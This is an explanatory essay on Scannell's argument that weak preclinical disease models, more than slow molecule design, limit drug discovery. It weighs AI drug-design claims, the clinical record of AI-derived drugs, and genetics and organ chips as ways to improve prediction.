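# Is poor predictive validity the bottleneck that AI drug discovery cannot fix?

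## Scannell's argument that weak disease models limit drug discovery

Drug discovery is the search for molecules that treat disease, and drug development is the testing that turns a few of them into approved medicines. The search usually starts from a target, a molecule in the body, most often a protein, that researchers hope a drug can act on. Chemists look for compounds that bind the target, often by screening large libraries, and then adjust the best ones over many rounds until they are potent, reach the right tissue and seem safe. Before testing a compound in people, researchers try it in preclinical models, which include cell assays, animals with an induced disease and computer simulations.

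Human trials come in three phases. Phase I mainly tests safety and dose, Phase II looks for first signs of efficacy in patients, and Phase III tests whether larger studies confirm the benefit. A regulator, in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then decides on approval. In *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools*, Mellnik and Scannell (2025) built an illustrative pipeline to match typical industry figures, in which about 54% of candidates pass Phase I, 34% of those pass Phase II, and 61% of those get through Phase III and approval. At these rates, about 11% of the drugs that enter human trials are approved. Presumably nearly all of the rest had worked in earlier tests in mice and cells.

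Jack Scannell has spent much of his career on the problem of how poorly preclinical models predict human outcomes. He trained as a neuroscientist, worked for years as an investment analyst covering drug companies, and now runs Etheros, a small biotech company working on neurodegeneration. He argues that poor prediction may be the main constraint on drug research, and that faster ways of making and testing candidates add little while it persists.

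### Eroom's law

Scannell's argument began with a graph he published with three co-authors in 2012. It showed that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010, a hundredfold fall overall. They called this trend Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards in reference to Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips.

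Research tools improved enormously over the same decades. Scannell and Bosley (2016) report in *When Quality Beats Quantity* that the number of drug-like molecules one chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold through the 1980s and 1990s, and that DNA sequencing has become over a billion times faster since the 1970s. Some other factor must have been large enough to cancel these gains.

The 2012 paper named four causes. The first was the "better than the Beatles" problem, in which a new drug has to beat a growing number of good, cheap generics. The second was the cautious regulator, since regulators tightened the rules with each drug scandal after thalidomide and rarely loosened them. The third was the habit of throwing money at problems, which the industry's high profits allowed. The fourth was the "basic research–brute force" bias, a tendency to overestimate how much molecular biology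 and mass screening raise the odds that a molecule will work in people. Most of Scannell's later work developed from this fourth cause.

In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Lubroth asked Scannell about the list in 2026, and he still stood by it for the years up to 2010. He would rename the "cautious regulator", because regulators mostly reflect what society will tolerate. He said the trend has been flat since about 2010. *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, his essay for the OECD, is slightly more optimistic. It describes a modest uptick, with yearly approvals roughly double the previous range of 20 to 30, though each new drug had fewer eligible patients, partly because more of the drugs treat rare diseases. On either account, the industry has recovered very little of the hundredfold loss in productivity.

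### The arithmetic of a weak test

Scannell and Jim Bosley treat drug research as a chain of decisions, while much of the writing on productivity treats it as a production line. In their model, every candidate has a score on some test and a true clinical value, which nobody knows until people take the drug. The test's predictive validity is the correlation between the two across all the candidates one might test. A test with a validity of 1 ranks candidates exactly by their benefit to humans, and a test with a validity of 0 does no better than chance. Candidates that score above a threshold go forward, and the rest are discarded.

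Validity differs from reliability, because a test can give the same wrong answer every time. A larger sample makes an unreliable test's results more consistent, but it doesn't make an invalid test valid.

What happens to the mix of candidates at each step follows a simple rule:

good-to-bad ratio after the test = good-to-bad ratio before it × (true positive rate ÷ false positive rate)

The true positive rate is the share of good candidates that pass, and the false positive rate is the share of bad ones that pass. Each later step multiplies the ratio again, so the effects of good and poor decisions compound.

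In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 candidates are good, and a test passes half of them. If it also passes 5% of the 990 bad ones, 5 good candidates come through alongside about 50 bad ones, so about 9% of those passed are good. This share is the test's positive predictive value. If a second test passes the same number of good candidates but only 1% of the bad ones, about 10 bad ones come through, and the share rises to about 34%. A company that ran trials on the candidates that passed the second test would see its success rate more than triple, even though the test found no additional good drugs.

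Scannell and Bosley relate these rates to the correlation by assuming that scores and true values follow a joint normal distribution, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve. Throughput is the number of candidates a test can assess for a given time or cost. Higher throughput allows a stricter threshold, because a laboratory that passes only the top thousandth must screen about 1,000 candidates for each one it keeps.

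Over much of the range studied, changing the correlation by 0.1 affected the positive predictive value more than changing throughput tenfold. Where the correlation was very low, increasing throughput by several orders of magnitude barely improved the positive predictive value.

Candidates that score highly on a weak test tend to be less good than their scores suggest. If test scores and true values are jointly normal, a candidate's expected true value, in standard deviations above average, is its score multiplied by the correlation between the two. Tightening the cutoff from the top 1 in 10,000 candidates to the top 1 in 100,000 raises it from about 3.7 standard deviations to about 4.3. At a correlation of 0.4, this increases the expected true value by about 0.2 standard deviations. Keeping the original cutoff and raising the correlation to 0.5 increases it by nearly 0.4. In 2022, Scannell,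 Bosley and colleagues worked through this case in *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, assuming that one candidate in 1,000 is good. The higher correlation doubled the positive predictive value, from 5% to 10%. Getting the same result from throughput alone would take about 40 times as many candidates.

Several weak tests in sequence are a poor substitute for one strong test. Suppose one candidate in ten is good and each test passes the top tenth. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 then needs 14 candidates per true positive, while two tests at 0.7 need 33 and three at 0.6 need 70, because each weak test rejects good candidates as well as bad ones. The single strong test still has the higher positive predictive value.

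These results apply to the early part of the process, where at most a tenth of candidates are good. They apply much less to late trials, where candidates start with better odds. Nobody in the industry prefers a bad model to a good one, but Scannell told Lubroth that it is surprising how far a slightly better model outperforms a slightly worse one.

### Why the good models disappear

The arithmetic alone cannot explain a sixty-year decline; validity must also have fallen. Scannell and Bosley propose that this could happen because the best models drop out of use. A good preclinical model leads to good drugs, which eventually lose their patents and become cheap generics. There is then little money in finding a slightly better drug, so researchers stop using the model. When a model doesn't lead to effective drugs, the disease stays untreated and researchers keep using the model for want of an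 alternative. For example, models of stomach acid secretion led to ulcer drugs so effective that the models were no longer needed, while cancer cell lines are still widely used despite decades of high attrition.

Antibiotics are the most striking case, though there the industry gave up good models by choice. In the early 1930s Gerhard Domagk tested probably no more than several hundred dyes, some of them in infected mice, and found Prontosil, the first useful antibacterial drug of its kind. In the late 1990s and early 2000s GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 screens of up to 500,000 compounds each against isolated bacterial targets and found no broad-spectrum candidate worth taking into trials. A compound that binds a purified protein may never get inside a living bacterium, or the bacterium may pump it out. Testing in infected mice could reveal such failures even if researchers hadn't anticipated them.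 A test in a dish would have missed Prontosil, because the body has to convert it into its active form.

The comparison is imperfect because GlaxoSmithKline wanted broad-spectrum antibiotics, which work against many kinds of bacteria and are harder to find, and its compound libraries were poorly suited to the task. Scannell and colleagues reply that Domagk's chemistry was limited too, and that the industry found plenty of broad-spectrum antibiotics from the 1940s to the 1960s with methods similar to Domagk's.

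Hepatitis C shows the opposite case, in which a better disease model helped drug discovery. Researchers isolated the virus in 1989 but could barely grow it in cells, so they had no practical way to test drugs against it. A decade later Volker Lohmann and colleagues made "replicons", cut-down viral genomes that copy themselves reliably in cultured cells. Researchers tested every class in the first wave of direct-acting drugs in replicons before it reached the clinic, and those drugs now cure the disease. This is about as close as the history comes to an experiment, because a stalled field began to progress after one new model arrived.

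Stroke is a less clear-cut case. By a 2007 count, 97 drugs that had shown some effect in animals had gone into human trials, and only aspirin and the clot-dissolver tPA had clearly worked. Rat brains differ from human ones in relevant ways, but much of the problem was how people ran the studies. In studies of tirilazad, one of the drugs that failed, animals got their dose a median of 10 minutes after the stroke, while patients got theirs after five hours. A careful experimenter could have closed some of that gap without any new biology.

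These cases are hand-picked, and the general claim rests on inference. Nobody has measured the average validity of the industry's models in 1960 or in 2010. Doing so would be very hard because candidates rejected by a test are never tried in people, so nobody learns which of them would have been good drugs. By the time there are enough human results to judge a field's models, those models are less needed. Scannell and Bosley also assumed a normal distribution, although when they reran their analysis with other distributions, the results were often similar and sometimes differed in predictable ways.

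A more awkward problem, which Scannell and Bosley point out themselves, is that their model allows another explanation for rising failure rates. As the stock of generics grows, a new drug must meet a higher standard to count as good, so good candidates become rarer. The same preclinical models then have a lower positive predictive value. A rising failure rate is therefore equally consistent with falling validity and a higher standard, and attrition figures alone can't be used to distinguish the two.

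Scannell thinks the popular explanation of Eroom's law, that researchers have already picked the low-hanging fruit, is circular. On the podcast Beginner's Mind, he said that someone who can judge the height of the fruit only by the speed of picking will blame the height whenever picking slows. People who offer this explanation also tend to forget how hard the old discoveries were, and they seldom say what the fruit is. It can't be molecules, because chemists could make a practically infinite number of compounds.

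Yet Scannell's theory is itself a low-hanging-fruit theory, in which the fruit is valid models of diseases that still need drugs. The theory is circular unless someone can judge a model's validity without first counting the drugs it yields.

### Judging models, and paying for them

In their 2022 paper, Scannell and colleagues concede that predictive validity can rarely be measured directly, and they aim for better-informed guesses. They propose that experts ask how much of the relevant human biology a model reproduces, whether its doses, timing and endpoints resemble those of a real trial, and whether the experiments were blinded, randomised and large enough. The experts would also state the model's "domain of validity", meaning the diseases and treatments for which its results ought to hold. In oncology, for example, the standard cell lines grow fast, and the older chemotherapy drugs that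 researchers selected with them work best in fast-growing cancers such as childhood leukaemia.

Scannell and colleagues want each disease model rated with a number and a range, such as a correlation of 0.7 that might be as low as 0.4 or as high as 0.8, because "4 out of 5" means different things to different people. Where enough drugs have already gone through human trials, they would test the successes and failures in the model to see whether its results distinguish them. For Alzheimer's disease, they estimate that an expert would need several weeks to adapt the criteria, then a week or two to assess each rodent model, which is trivial next to the cost of a trial. But when researchers reviewed 28 of the brochures that companies prepare for doctors running Phase I trials, fewer than a third gave any justification for the choice of animal model. It is still unknown whether high scores on such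 criteria are associated with success in patients, and Scannell and colleagues propose using archived programmes to find out.

Part of the neglect comes from the way companies value drugs. The standard formula multiplies the eventual reward by the chance of passing each stage and subtracts the costs, weighted in the same way. Mellnik and Scannell object that a single pass rate combines right decisions to advance good drugs with wrong decisions to advance bad ones. They imagine two Phase II trials with the same cost and chance of a pass. One uses a noisy symptom scale with a large placebo response, and the other uses a clean biological marker tied to the cause of the disease. A pass in the second trial is far more informative about the drug, but the formula doesn't provide a way to value that extra information.

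Their "tripartite" model distinguishes the result a study reports, the true effect behind that result, and the drug's underlying capacity to succeed technically and commercially. Predictive validity links the last two. What a company believes about a drug after one stage becomes its starting point for the next. In their illustration, a candidate begins with about a 5% chance of earning a positive return, which rises to 38% once it has passed preclinical testing and all three clinical phases. If every stage had zero validity but the same pass rates, the chance would still be 5% at the end, even though the company would have spent the same amount.

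In the tripartite model, small gains in validity make a large difference only when good candidates are rare and the test passes few candidates. For a single trial that 39% of candidates pass, raising validity from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the chance of a positive return by 18% in relative terms, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases that chance by only 1.5%. Even a highly valid test cannot concentrate the good candidates very much if it passes four in ten.

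Even a company that made this calculation might not build the better model. Patents protect new molecules well but do little to protect the knowledge that a target works. Once early trial results are public, rivals can make their own drugs against the same target without having paid for the model that was used to identify it. Oncology researchers told Scannell that this was why they stuck with models they knew to be poor. Scannell told Lubroth that company scientists hesitate to call their models rubbish because management might cut their programmes. Academics get little credit for spending months checking whether a particular mouse model responds to drugs as patients do. In *Useful Fictions or Distorting Frames?*, Shaywitz (2026) thought that industry veterans would immediately recognise this description.

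Scannell has a stake in this argument, since in 2022 he declared a consulting business whose clients included firms selling screening and disease models. The mathematics is fairly standard, though, and he and Bosley published their code, so anyone can rerun it.

### What follows for AI

In the OECD essay, Scannell expected AI to help only incrementally because it had advanced furthest in chemistry, which was rarely the slow step, and because the biological data on the hardest diseases were too poor to learn from. He raised a similar question in 2026, asking why AI tools should raise overall productivity when cheap sequencing, protein crystallography and transgenic mice did not. He also co-wrote a journal Perspective on the subject that year, according to the Timmerman Report.

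Scannell now thinks AI's usefulness depends on the data and biological models it is used with. Feeding it data from poor biological models, he told Lubroth, "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second." He still encounters AI companies that seem to have chosen a biological model because it was the easiest to automate. He thinks quality matters more than quantity but that having both is better, and he is enthusiastic about firms that start from human data or realistic biology and then use AI to explore more widely. His examples include Noetik and Axiom, as well as three companies he advises, Orakl Oncology, Valid Therapeutics and Biotx.ai.

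The 2016 model supports both of his claims. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is good, and AI lets a laboratory screen a million candidates for each one it picks, up from 10,000. The chance that a pick is good then rises from about 1% to a little under 2% if the test's validity is 0.2, and from just over 50% to more than 90% if it is 0.8.

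## The case for faster AI design, and the clinical record so far

Companies that use AI to find drugs see the problem differently. Demis Hassabis, who also runs Google DeepMind, founded Isomorphic Labs within Alphabet in 2021. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion of new funding in November, he said the company began from a conviction that biology "could be understood and modelled at the most fundamental molecular level". Neil Mehta, whose firm co-led the round, called the search for medicines "an optimization challenge of almost infinite scale". If they are right, better models and more computing should produce more medicines. But on Scannell's account, benefit to patients is what is worth optimising, and nobody can measure it until people take the drug.

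### Faster design and better molecules

The simplest argument for AI drug design is speed. Insilico Medicine's lead drug, rentosertib, treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The company's software analysed molecular data from patients' tissue, picked a protein called TNIK as the target, and generated and refined compounds to block it. The review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* puts the time from target to optimised compound at about 18 months, against a typical four to five years. A company that works this fast can try more ideas for the same money, though by Scannell's calculations extra candidates add little when the test that ranks them has poor predictive validity.

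Recursion Pharmaceuticals puts more of its effort into biology. According to Dubach's *AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds*, it runs millions of automated experiments a week and has 65 petabytes of biological data, mostly images. This work comes closer to answering Scannell's argument because it produces new evidence about disease as well as new molecules. How much it helps depends on how closely the cells in those experiments resemble diseased tissue in a patient.

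Isomorphic has concentrated on designing the molecule. Its engine, IsoDDE, predicts how a compound will sit in a protein and how tightly it will bind. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) reports that the engine placed small molecules correctly about half the time on the test cases least like its training data. AlphaFold 3, the earlier model from Isomorphic and Google DeepMind, was correct about a quarter of the time. IsoDDE can also find pockets that stay hidden when a protein is examined alone. This matters for more than speed, because some proteins known to be involved in disease have no obvious place for a drug to bind. Novartis doubled its programmes with Isomorphic to six in 2025, and Dubach notes that the new ones were for targets Novartis considered particularly challenging.

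Dubach also reports that the engine's predictions of binding strength had a correlation of 0.85 with measured values, compared with 0.78 for the standard physics-based method. But accurate predictions of binding can still have low predictive validity. For example, if measured binding correlates with patient benefit at 0.3, and the predictions carry no other information about benefit, then multiplying the correlations gives about 0.26 for Isomorphic's engine and 0.23 for the older method. The 0.07 improvement in correlation with binding would add only about 0.02 to the correlation with patient benefit.

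A better argument for good molecules is that they give the target a fairer test. A drug can fail in Phase II even though its target was right, because too little of it reaches the diseased tissue or because it hits other proteins and causes side effects that keep the dose too low. Researchers learn little about the target from such a trial and may wrongly abandon it. Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Drug R&D*, accepts that some programmes fail because of poor exposure, weak action on the target or badly designed trials. If flaws in the molecule are a common cause of failure, better chemistry should raise success rates in Phase II as well as Phase I, and the clinical record offers a way to check this.

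### What Hassabis has forecast

In April 2025, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether AI could end all disease. He said it was "within reach" and, according to Business Today's *AI could kill all disease in just 10 years* (2025), added, "Maybe within the next decade or so, I don't see why not." He also told CBS News that designing one drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI might cut the time to months or even weeks.

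The ten years Hassabis mentioned is close to the usual estimate for the whole process, including human trials. The review *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives a range of 10–15 years, with a median of 8.3 years for the clinical phase. Even if design were instant, most of that time would remain. Hassabis has been more cautious elsewhere. Dubach quotes him saying that AlphaFold alone will never solve drug design, and that the field needs "half a dozen more breakthroughs of that magnitude".

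Isomorphic had not announced a first human dose by late November 2026. Jensen (2026) wrote in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* that the new money would help the company move from developing models to bringing medicines to the clinic. The funding announcement did not name the first candidate or give a date for dosing. According to AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026), the company aims to begin dosing by the end of 2026, a year later than its earlier goal. For now, the evidence on how AI-derived drugs perform in people comes from other companies.

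### Success rates and their denominators

Jayatunga and colleagues published the first systematic count in 2024. They searched the pipelines of more than 100 biotech companies built around AI and found 75 drugs that had entered human trials since 2015. The review *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* reports that, in their data, 21 of 24 drugs succeeded in Phase I (88%) and 4 of 10 succeeded in Phase II (40%). Another review, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, puts the historical rates at 40–65% for Phase I and about 40% for Phase II.

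With so few drugs, the uncertainty is large. The 95% confidence interval for Phase I runs from about 68% to 97%, so the advantage over the historical range is probably real for this group of drugs. For Phase II, the interval runs from about 12% to 74%. If the true rate were 50%, well above the industry's, ten drugs would still produce four or fewer successes 38% of the time. It would take around 100 Phase II results to have the standard 80% chance of detecting a rise from 34% to 47%.

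*IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) describes a newer comparison by IQVIA, a firm that sells data and trial services to drug companies. The firm's analysts matched AI-enabled programmes at small companies with other programmes at companies of the same kind and size. Over the most recent three years, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes succeeded in Phase I, substantially more than their peers. In Phase II they did about as well as their peers, and too few had reached the end of Phase III to analyse. Roland calls the group "relatively small" and gives no counts, so the 75% comes without a margin of error. Success rates across the industry did not change from the previous year.

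The two studies counted different things, so the drop from 88% to 75% isn't evidence of decline. Jayatunga and colleagues included vaccines, old drugs for which AI had found a new use, and drugs against targets that AI had found. IQVIA's analysts included only programmes where they could verify that AI had played a part. There is no agreed threshold for calling a drug AI-derived, so someone who wants the record to look better or worse can choose a definition that suits them.

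The choice of targets is a bigger problem for the Phase I result. Roland says the largest share of IQVIA's programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically against a known target. Andreas Bender and colleagues, cited in the cancer review, observe that established biology and chemistry carry less risk of safety or absorption problems. An AI company that picks well-studied targets might therefore do well in Phase I with ordinary molecules. IQVIA's matching by company size doesn't correct for this unless the peers chose equally familiar targets.

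### What a better Phase I is worth

If the Phase I advantage is real and comes entirely from AI, it would raise the overall success rate in Mellnik and Scannell's illustrative pipeline from about 11% to 16%. That pipeline has pass rates of 54%, 34% and 61%, and the calculation raises the Phase I rate from 54% to 75%. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives a lower baseline of 7.9%, which the same proportional gain would raise to about 11%.

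The table compares this with an equal proportional gain in Phase II, from 34% to 47%.

| Scenario | Overall success | Phase I entries per approval | Phase II entries per approval | Phase III entries per approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 11% | 8.9 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Phase I success raised to 75% | 16% | 6.4 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Phase II success raised to 47% | 16% | 6.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 |

Both changes produce the same number of approvals from each hundred drugs that enter trials. But with the Phase I gain, a company still needs nearly five Phase II trials for every approval, and these cost much more than Phase I trials. The Phase II gain reduces that number by more than one. Better chemistry could produce the Phase II gain if one in five Phase II failures were caused by flaws in the molecule and every drug with those flaws fixed then passed.

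A higher Phase I success rate is still worth having. Getting 39% more approvals from the same number of drugs would be a large change by the standards of the past 70 years, but much too small to undo a hundredfold fall in productivity.

### The main drugs

Rentosertib has the best claim to be AI-derived from start to finish. In its Phase IIa trial, 71 patients took one of several doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* reports that lung capacity rose by 98.4 mL on the top dose and fell by 20.3 mL on placebo. This is encouraging, especially as one of the lead investigators says nobody had linked the drug's target, TNIK, to fibrosis before. However, the groups were small, 12 weeks is short for a chronic disease, and the trial's primary endpoint was safety. A Phase III trial, which dosed its first patient in September 2026, will compare the drug with placebo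 for a year in about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres.

Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, has got further. In two pivotal Phase III trials, 69–71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% on placebo. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it by using physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and Takeda later acquired it. The FDA should decide on it in the first quarter of 2027, and if it is approved, many people will call it the first AI drug. Peter Tummino, Nimbus's head of research, said "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound identified in 2020. Zasocitinib supports the claim that computers can help make an excellent molecule, but because its target, TYK2, was already known, it offers little evidence that AI can identify which protein a drug should act on.

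Generate Biomedicines also has an antibody in Phase III, for severe asthma, which the company says it "optimized using AI". It plans to enrol 786 people in each of two trials and expects results around the end of 2028.

Other AI-derived drugs have failed. Recursion's REC-994, for a disorder of the brain's blood vessels, showed limited efficacy, and the review *AI in Drug Discovery* links the result to cuts in the company's pipeline. Verge Genomics used AI to find VRG50635, a treatment for ALS, which destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the drug never got past an early-stage trial. BenevolentAI cut 30% of its workforce after its lead drug failed.

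Companies sometimes drop a drug for reasons that have little to do with the molecule. Exscientia, which Recursion later acquired, stopped one programme when a rival's data suggested that drugs of that type had limited effect. Its compound for obsessive-compulsive disorder, DSP-1181, went no further than Phase I despite a good safety profile. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that such decisions often depend on competition and strategy. This makes success rates harder to interpret, since a molecule can meet its design goals and still count as a failure.

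By mid-November 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI had discovered or designed.

### How sceptics read the record

The fullest sceptical account is a Perspective in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* by Bender (lead author), Scannell, Shaywitz and others. They call the evidence of clinical impact "disappointingly limited". To find out where progress would help most, they modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and probability of success at each stage of development. Raising the probability of clinical success, especially around Phase II, had the largest effect. Yet much AI work is on the earlier task of finding molecules that bind a target, because researchers have plenty of labelled data for it.

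Bender and colleagues distinguish these molecules, called ligands, from drugs. Public databases list more than a million ligands with known biological activity, but only thousands of drugs are on the market. A drug also has to reach the right tissue in sufficient amounts, avoid affecting other proteins, be safe and help the patient. A model that produces ligands ten times faster may do little for a team whose molecules fail to meet one of these other requirements. Daphne Koller, the founder of the AI company insitro, similarly thinks the industry is making good molecules for the wrong targets.

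Bender and colleagues also object to how developers judge their models. Two models can have the same average benchmark score even though one is better at picking the few compounds worth pursuing and the other is better at rejecting bad ones. Bender and colleagues would rather know whether a model changed a decision, such as which compound to advance or which programme to stop. A benchmark like the one on which IsoDDE beat AlphaFold 3 can't show that.

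Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who writes the blog *In the Pipeline*, takes a similar view of the underlying data. In comments on the Perspective quoted in *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026), he wrote that nobody knows how to clean up and categorise the data on cells for machine learning, or whether it can be done. He is more doubtful than Scannell, who thinks AI could be very useful with good enough biology.

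Some investors who like the technology expect it to make productivity worse for a while. Bruce Booth, a venture capitalist who describes himself as a believer in AI for biology, worries in an essay that an abundance of new candidates will add to the industry's productivity problem. Pearlman (2026), who discusses the essay in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, compares Phase II to a single slow toll booth fed by seven lanes of traffic. If candidates become cheap while the Phase II pass rate stays at about a third, companies will pay for more failed trials as well as more successful ones.

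It may be too early to judge these drugs. Of the 75 in the 2024 count, 67 were still in trials in 2023. The compounds now finishing Phase II also come from older software. Zasocitinib dates from 2020, before AlphaFold 3 or IsoDDE existed, and no drug from Isomorphic's engine has a clinical result. The clinical record therefore doesn't test today's tools, so companies can't cite it as evidence for them. Bender and colleagues are unsympathetic to the argument that the drugs need more time, because "many AI proponents have claimed these timelines will be meaningfully shortened".

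### Whether flat Phase II results support Scannell

If AI has improved molecules but not predictions of whether they will help patients, its drugs should do well on safety and no better than usual on efficacy. Both counts fit this pattern, so they are consistent with Scannell's account, but they fall well short of confirming it.

Ten drugs are too few to rule out a sizeable improvement in Phase II. A difficult mix of diseases could also hide a real gain behind the flat rate, since about half the trials in the 2024 count were in oncology, where the chance of getting through all three phases is below 5%, according to the cancer review. The preference for known targets should have the opposite effect, because familiar biology ought to make Phase II easier. Average results on easier problems would be slightly worse news for the companies than they first appear.

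A more direct test would compare AI-derived drugs across diseases. If Scannell is right, they should succeed where the preclinical models are good and fail where the models are poor, however well designed the molecules are. Zasocitinib's success in psoriasis and VRG50635's failure in ALS would fit this pattern, but two cases picked after the results are known are weak evidence. Rentosertib is a cleaner test because Insilico chose a new target before anyone knew whether blocking it would help patients. The trial registry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main Phase III results.

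## Whether genetics, organ chips and virtual cells can improve prediction

Many researchers accept that preclinical models predict poorly and think they can fix the problem. Some look for better evidence in genetic differences between people, some grow human tissue in the laboratory, and others train AI models on data from millions of cells. Of the three approaches, genetics has by far the most evidence from completed drug programmes.

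### Human genetics

People inherit different versions of the same genes, and some versions weaken a protein or reduce how much of it the body makes. Such a variant acts like a drug that blocks the protein. For example, people with variants that disable the gene PCSK9 have lower LDL cholesterol and less coronary heart disease, and drugs that block the PCSK9 protein turned out to prevent heart attacks. This evidence comes from humans, and the disease can't have caused the variants, because people have them from conception.

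Researchers find most of these links through genome-wide association studies, which look for variants that are more common in people with a disease. Others come from Mendelian disorders, in which a fault in a single gene causes the illness.

Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, measured how well genetic evidence predicts whether a drug programme will succeed. They took 29,476 pairs of drug target and disease from a commercial database of programmes added since 2000 and compared them with about 82,000 known links between genes and traits. They counted a pair as genetically supported if the target's gene was linked to the same disease or a very similar one, and 7.3% of pairs qualified. Programmes with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to the market as those without it, and 3.7 times as likely when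 the support came from Mendelian evidence.

If 11% of all programmes succeed, a ratio of 2.6 means that about 26% of those with genetic support do, compared with about 10% of the rest. Nearly three-quarters of the supported programmes still fail. But the benefit is largest in Phases II and III, where trials test efficacy, and smallest in Phase I, whereas AI-derived drugs have so far shown the opposite pattern.

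A newer analysis of 100,526 association studies, *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* (Tsepilov, Suveges and colleagues, 2026), put the ratio slightly higher, at 2.76. It rose to 4.8 when the variant changed the protein itself and the gene was linked to two to five areas of medicine. Genes linked to many more areas tended to be riskier targets. The 4.8 is probably optimistic because Tsepilov and colleagues chose the criteria using the same approval records they used to measure success. They also trained the model that matches variants to genes partly on examples from advanced clinical trials.

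Most of the genetic support in these studies came to light after the drug programmes had begun. This is an advantage, because companies that didn't know about the support can't have favoured those programmes with better molecules or larger trials. But the studies don't show how well companies would do if they chose targets by genetic support from the start. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, tested whether genetic evidence predicted later successes and found that it did for Mendelian links.

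In type 2 diabetes, for example, Minikel and colleagues found that marketed drugs targeted 4 of the 19 genes with Mendelian links to the disease, but only another three of the 862 genes from association studies. Genetic support is therefore useful for choosing between existing programmes, but a long list of associated genes is a poor guide to which one to start with. AI hasn't solved this problem yet. *Benchmarking genome-wide association study causal gene prioritization for drug discovery* found that, across 445 diseases, a widely used machine-learning score was no better at picking out future approved targets than choosing the gene nearest to the variant.

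Even strong genetic evidence can mislead. People who inherit high levels of lipoprotein(a), a particle that carries cholesterol, have more heart attacks, and Novartis developed pelacarsen to lower it. The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reports that the drug cut levels by 78% in a Phase III trial of more than 8,300 adults with cardiovascular disease, yet had no effect on how soon they had a heart attack, stroke or other major event. One possible reason is that inherited variants affect lipoprotein(a) levels throughout life, while these patients started treatment after they had developed cardiovascular disease.

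### Keys, locks and shotguns

In her essay *Drug Discovery Has No Magic Wands*, Daphne Koller argues for working on targets first. She divides drug discovery into three tasks: getting from a disease to a mechanism, from the mechanism to a drug, and from the drug to the right patients. AI has made most of its visible progress on the second. As Shaywitz summarises her argument, the industry is getting good at making drugs, but often for the wrong targets.

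Her evidence is in a companion piece, Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*. In one study of 640 drugs that reached pivotal trials, 54% failed, and 57% of those failures were for lack of efficacy, compared with 17% for safety. AstraZeneca introduced stricter checks on targets, drug exposure and patient selection, and its success rate from choosing a candidate to completing Phase III rose from 4% to 19%. According to the company, the main remaining cause of failure was a wrong hypothesis about the disease. Because AstraZeneca changed several things at once, the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from better targets.

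Companies have been concentrating on familiar targets. About a quarter of the drug–target pairs in the 2024 pipeline involved 37 targets, and the number of new targets entering each year had fallen from around 100 before the pandemic to 30. Koller has a commercial interest in the argument because her company, insitro, uses machine learning to find targets.

Scannell agrees that a target with human genetic evidence is more likely to succeed than most, and he thinks a focus on single targets may be right for viral infections and diseases caused by one gene. But he complains of "genetic triumphalism" about other diseases. Many psychiatric drugs, and perhaps some cancer drugs, act on several proteins at once, and he calls these "magic shotguns". He told Lubroth that, when he last looked, there was no simple relationship between the receptors a psychiatric drug binds and its effects on people,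 and that genomics had produced little in that field. A search that begins with one gene would probably miss such drugs. It would also miss drugs like metformin, a diabetes medicine whose mechanism researchers still dispute.

He describes an older alternative. In the 1960s, James Black developed beta-blockers by testing compounds on pieces of beating guinea pig heart. In the early 1970s, his team refined its ulcer drugs partly in live animals, where they could measure stomach acid, drug levels and side effects in the same experiment. Each round was slow and covered few compounds, but researchers could identify potent but otherwise useless molecules early. With target-based screening, chemists often learned this only after working on potency for years.

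Data from Minikel and colleagues partly support him. Of the 450 targets with marketed drugs, 42 account for 39% of approved pairings, and many of these drugs control pain, inflammation or mood across a range of diseases. Genetic support was less common for such widely used targets. The target of the GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity also has limited genetic support. Tsepilov and colleagues found only modest associations, from a recent study of American veterans, and the first of these drugs had already reached the market in 2005. Genetic support would therefore be a good reason to back a programme, but the lack of it is a weak reason to reject one.

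### Organoids and organ chips

An organoid is a small clump of tissue, grown from stem cells or a patient's cells, that develops some of the structure of a real organ. An organ chip keeps living cells in tiny channels and pumps fluid past them to imitate conditions in the body. Both let researchers test drugs on human tissue before giving them to people.

The best-known evaluation is of a liver chip made by the Boston company Emulate. Ewart, Apostolou and colleagues (2022), in *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology*, tested 27 drugs with known effects on the liver on 870 chips under blinded conditions. The chip flagged 87% of the harmful drugs (its sensitivity) and raised no false alarms about the harmless ones (a specificity of 100%). Some of the harmful drugs had looked safe in animals before injuring patients.

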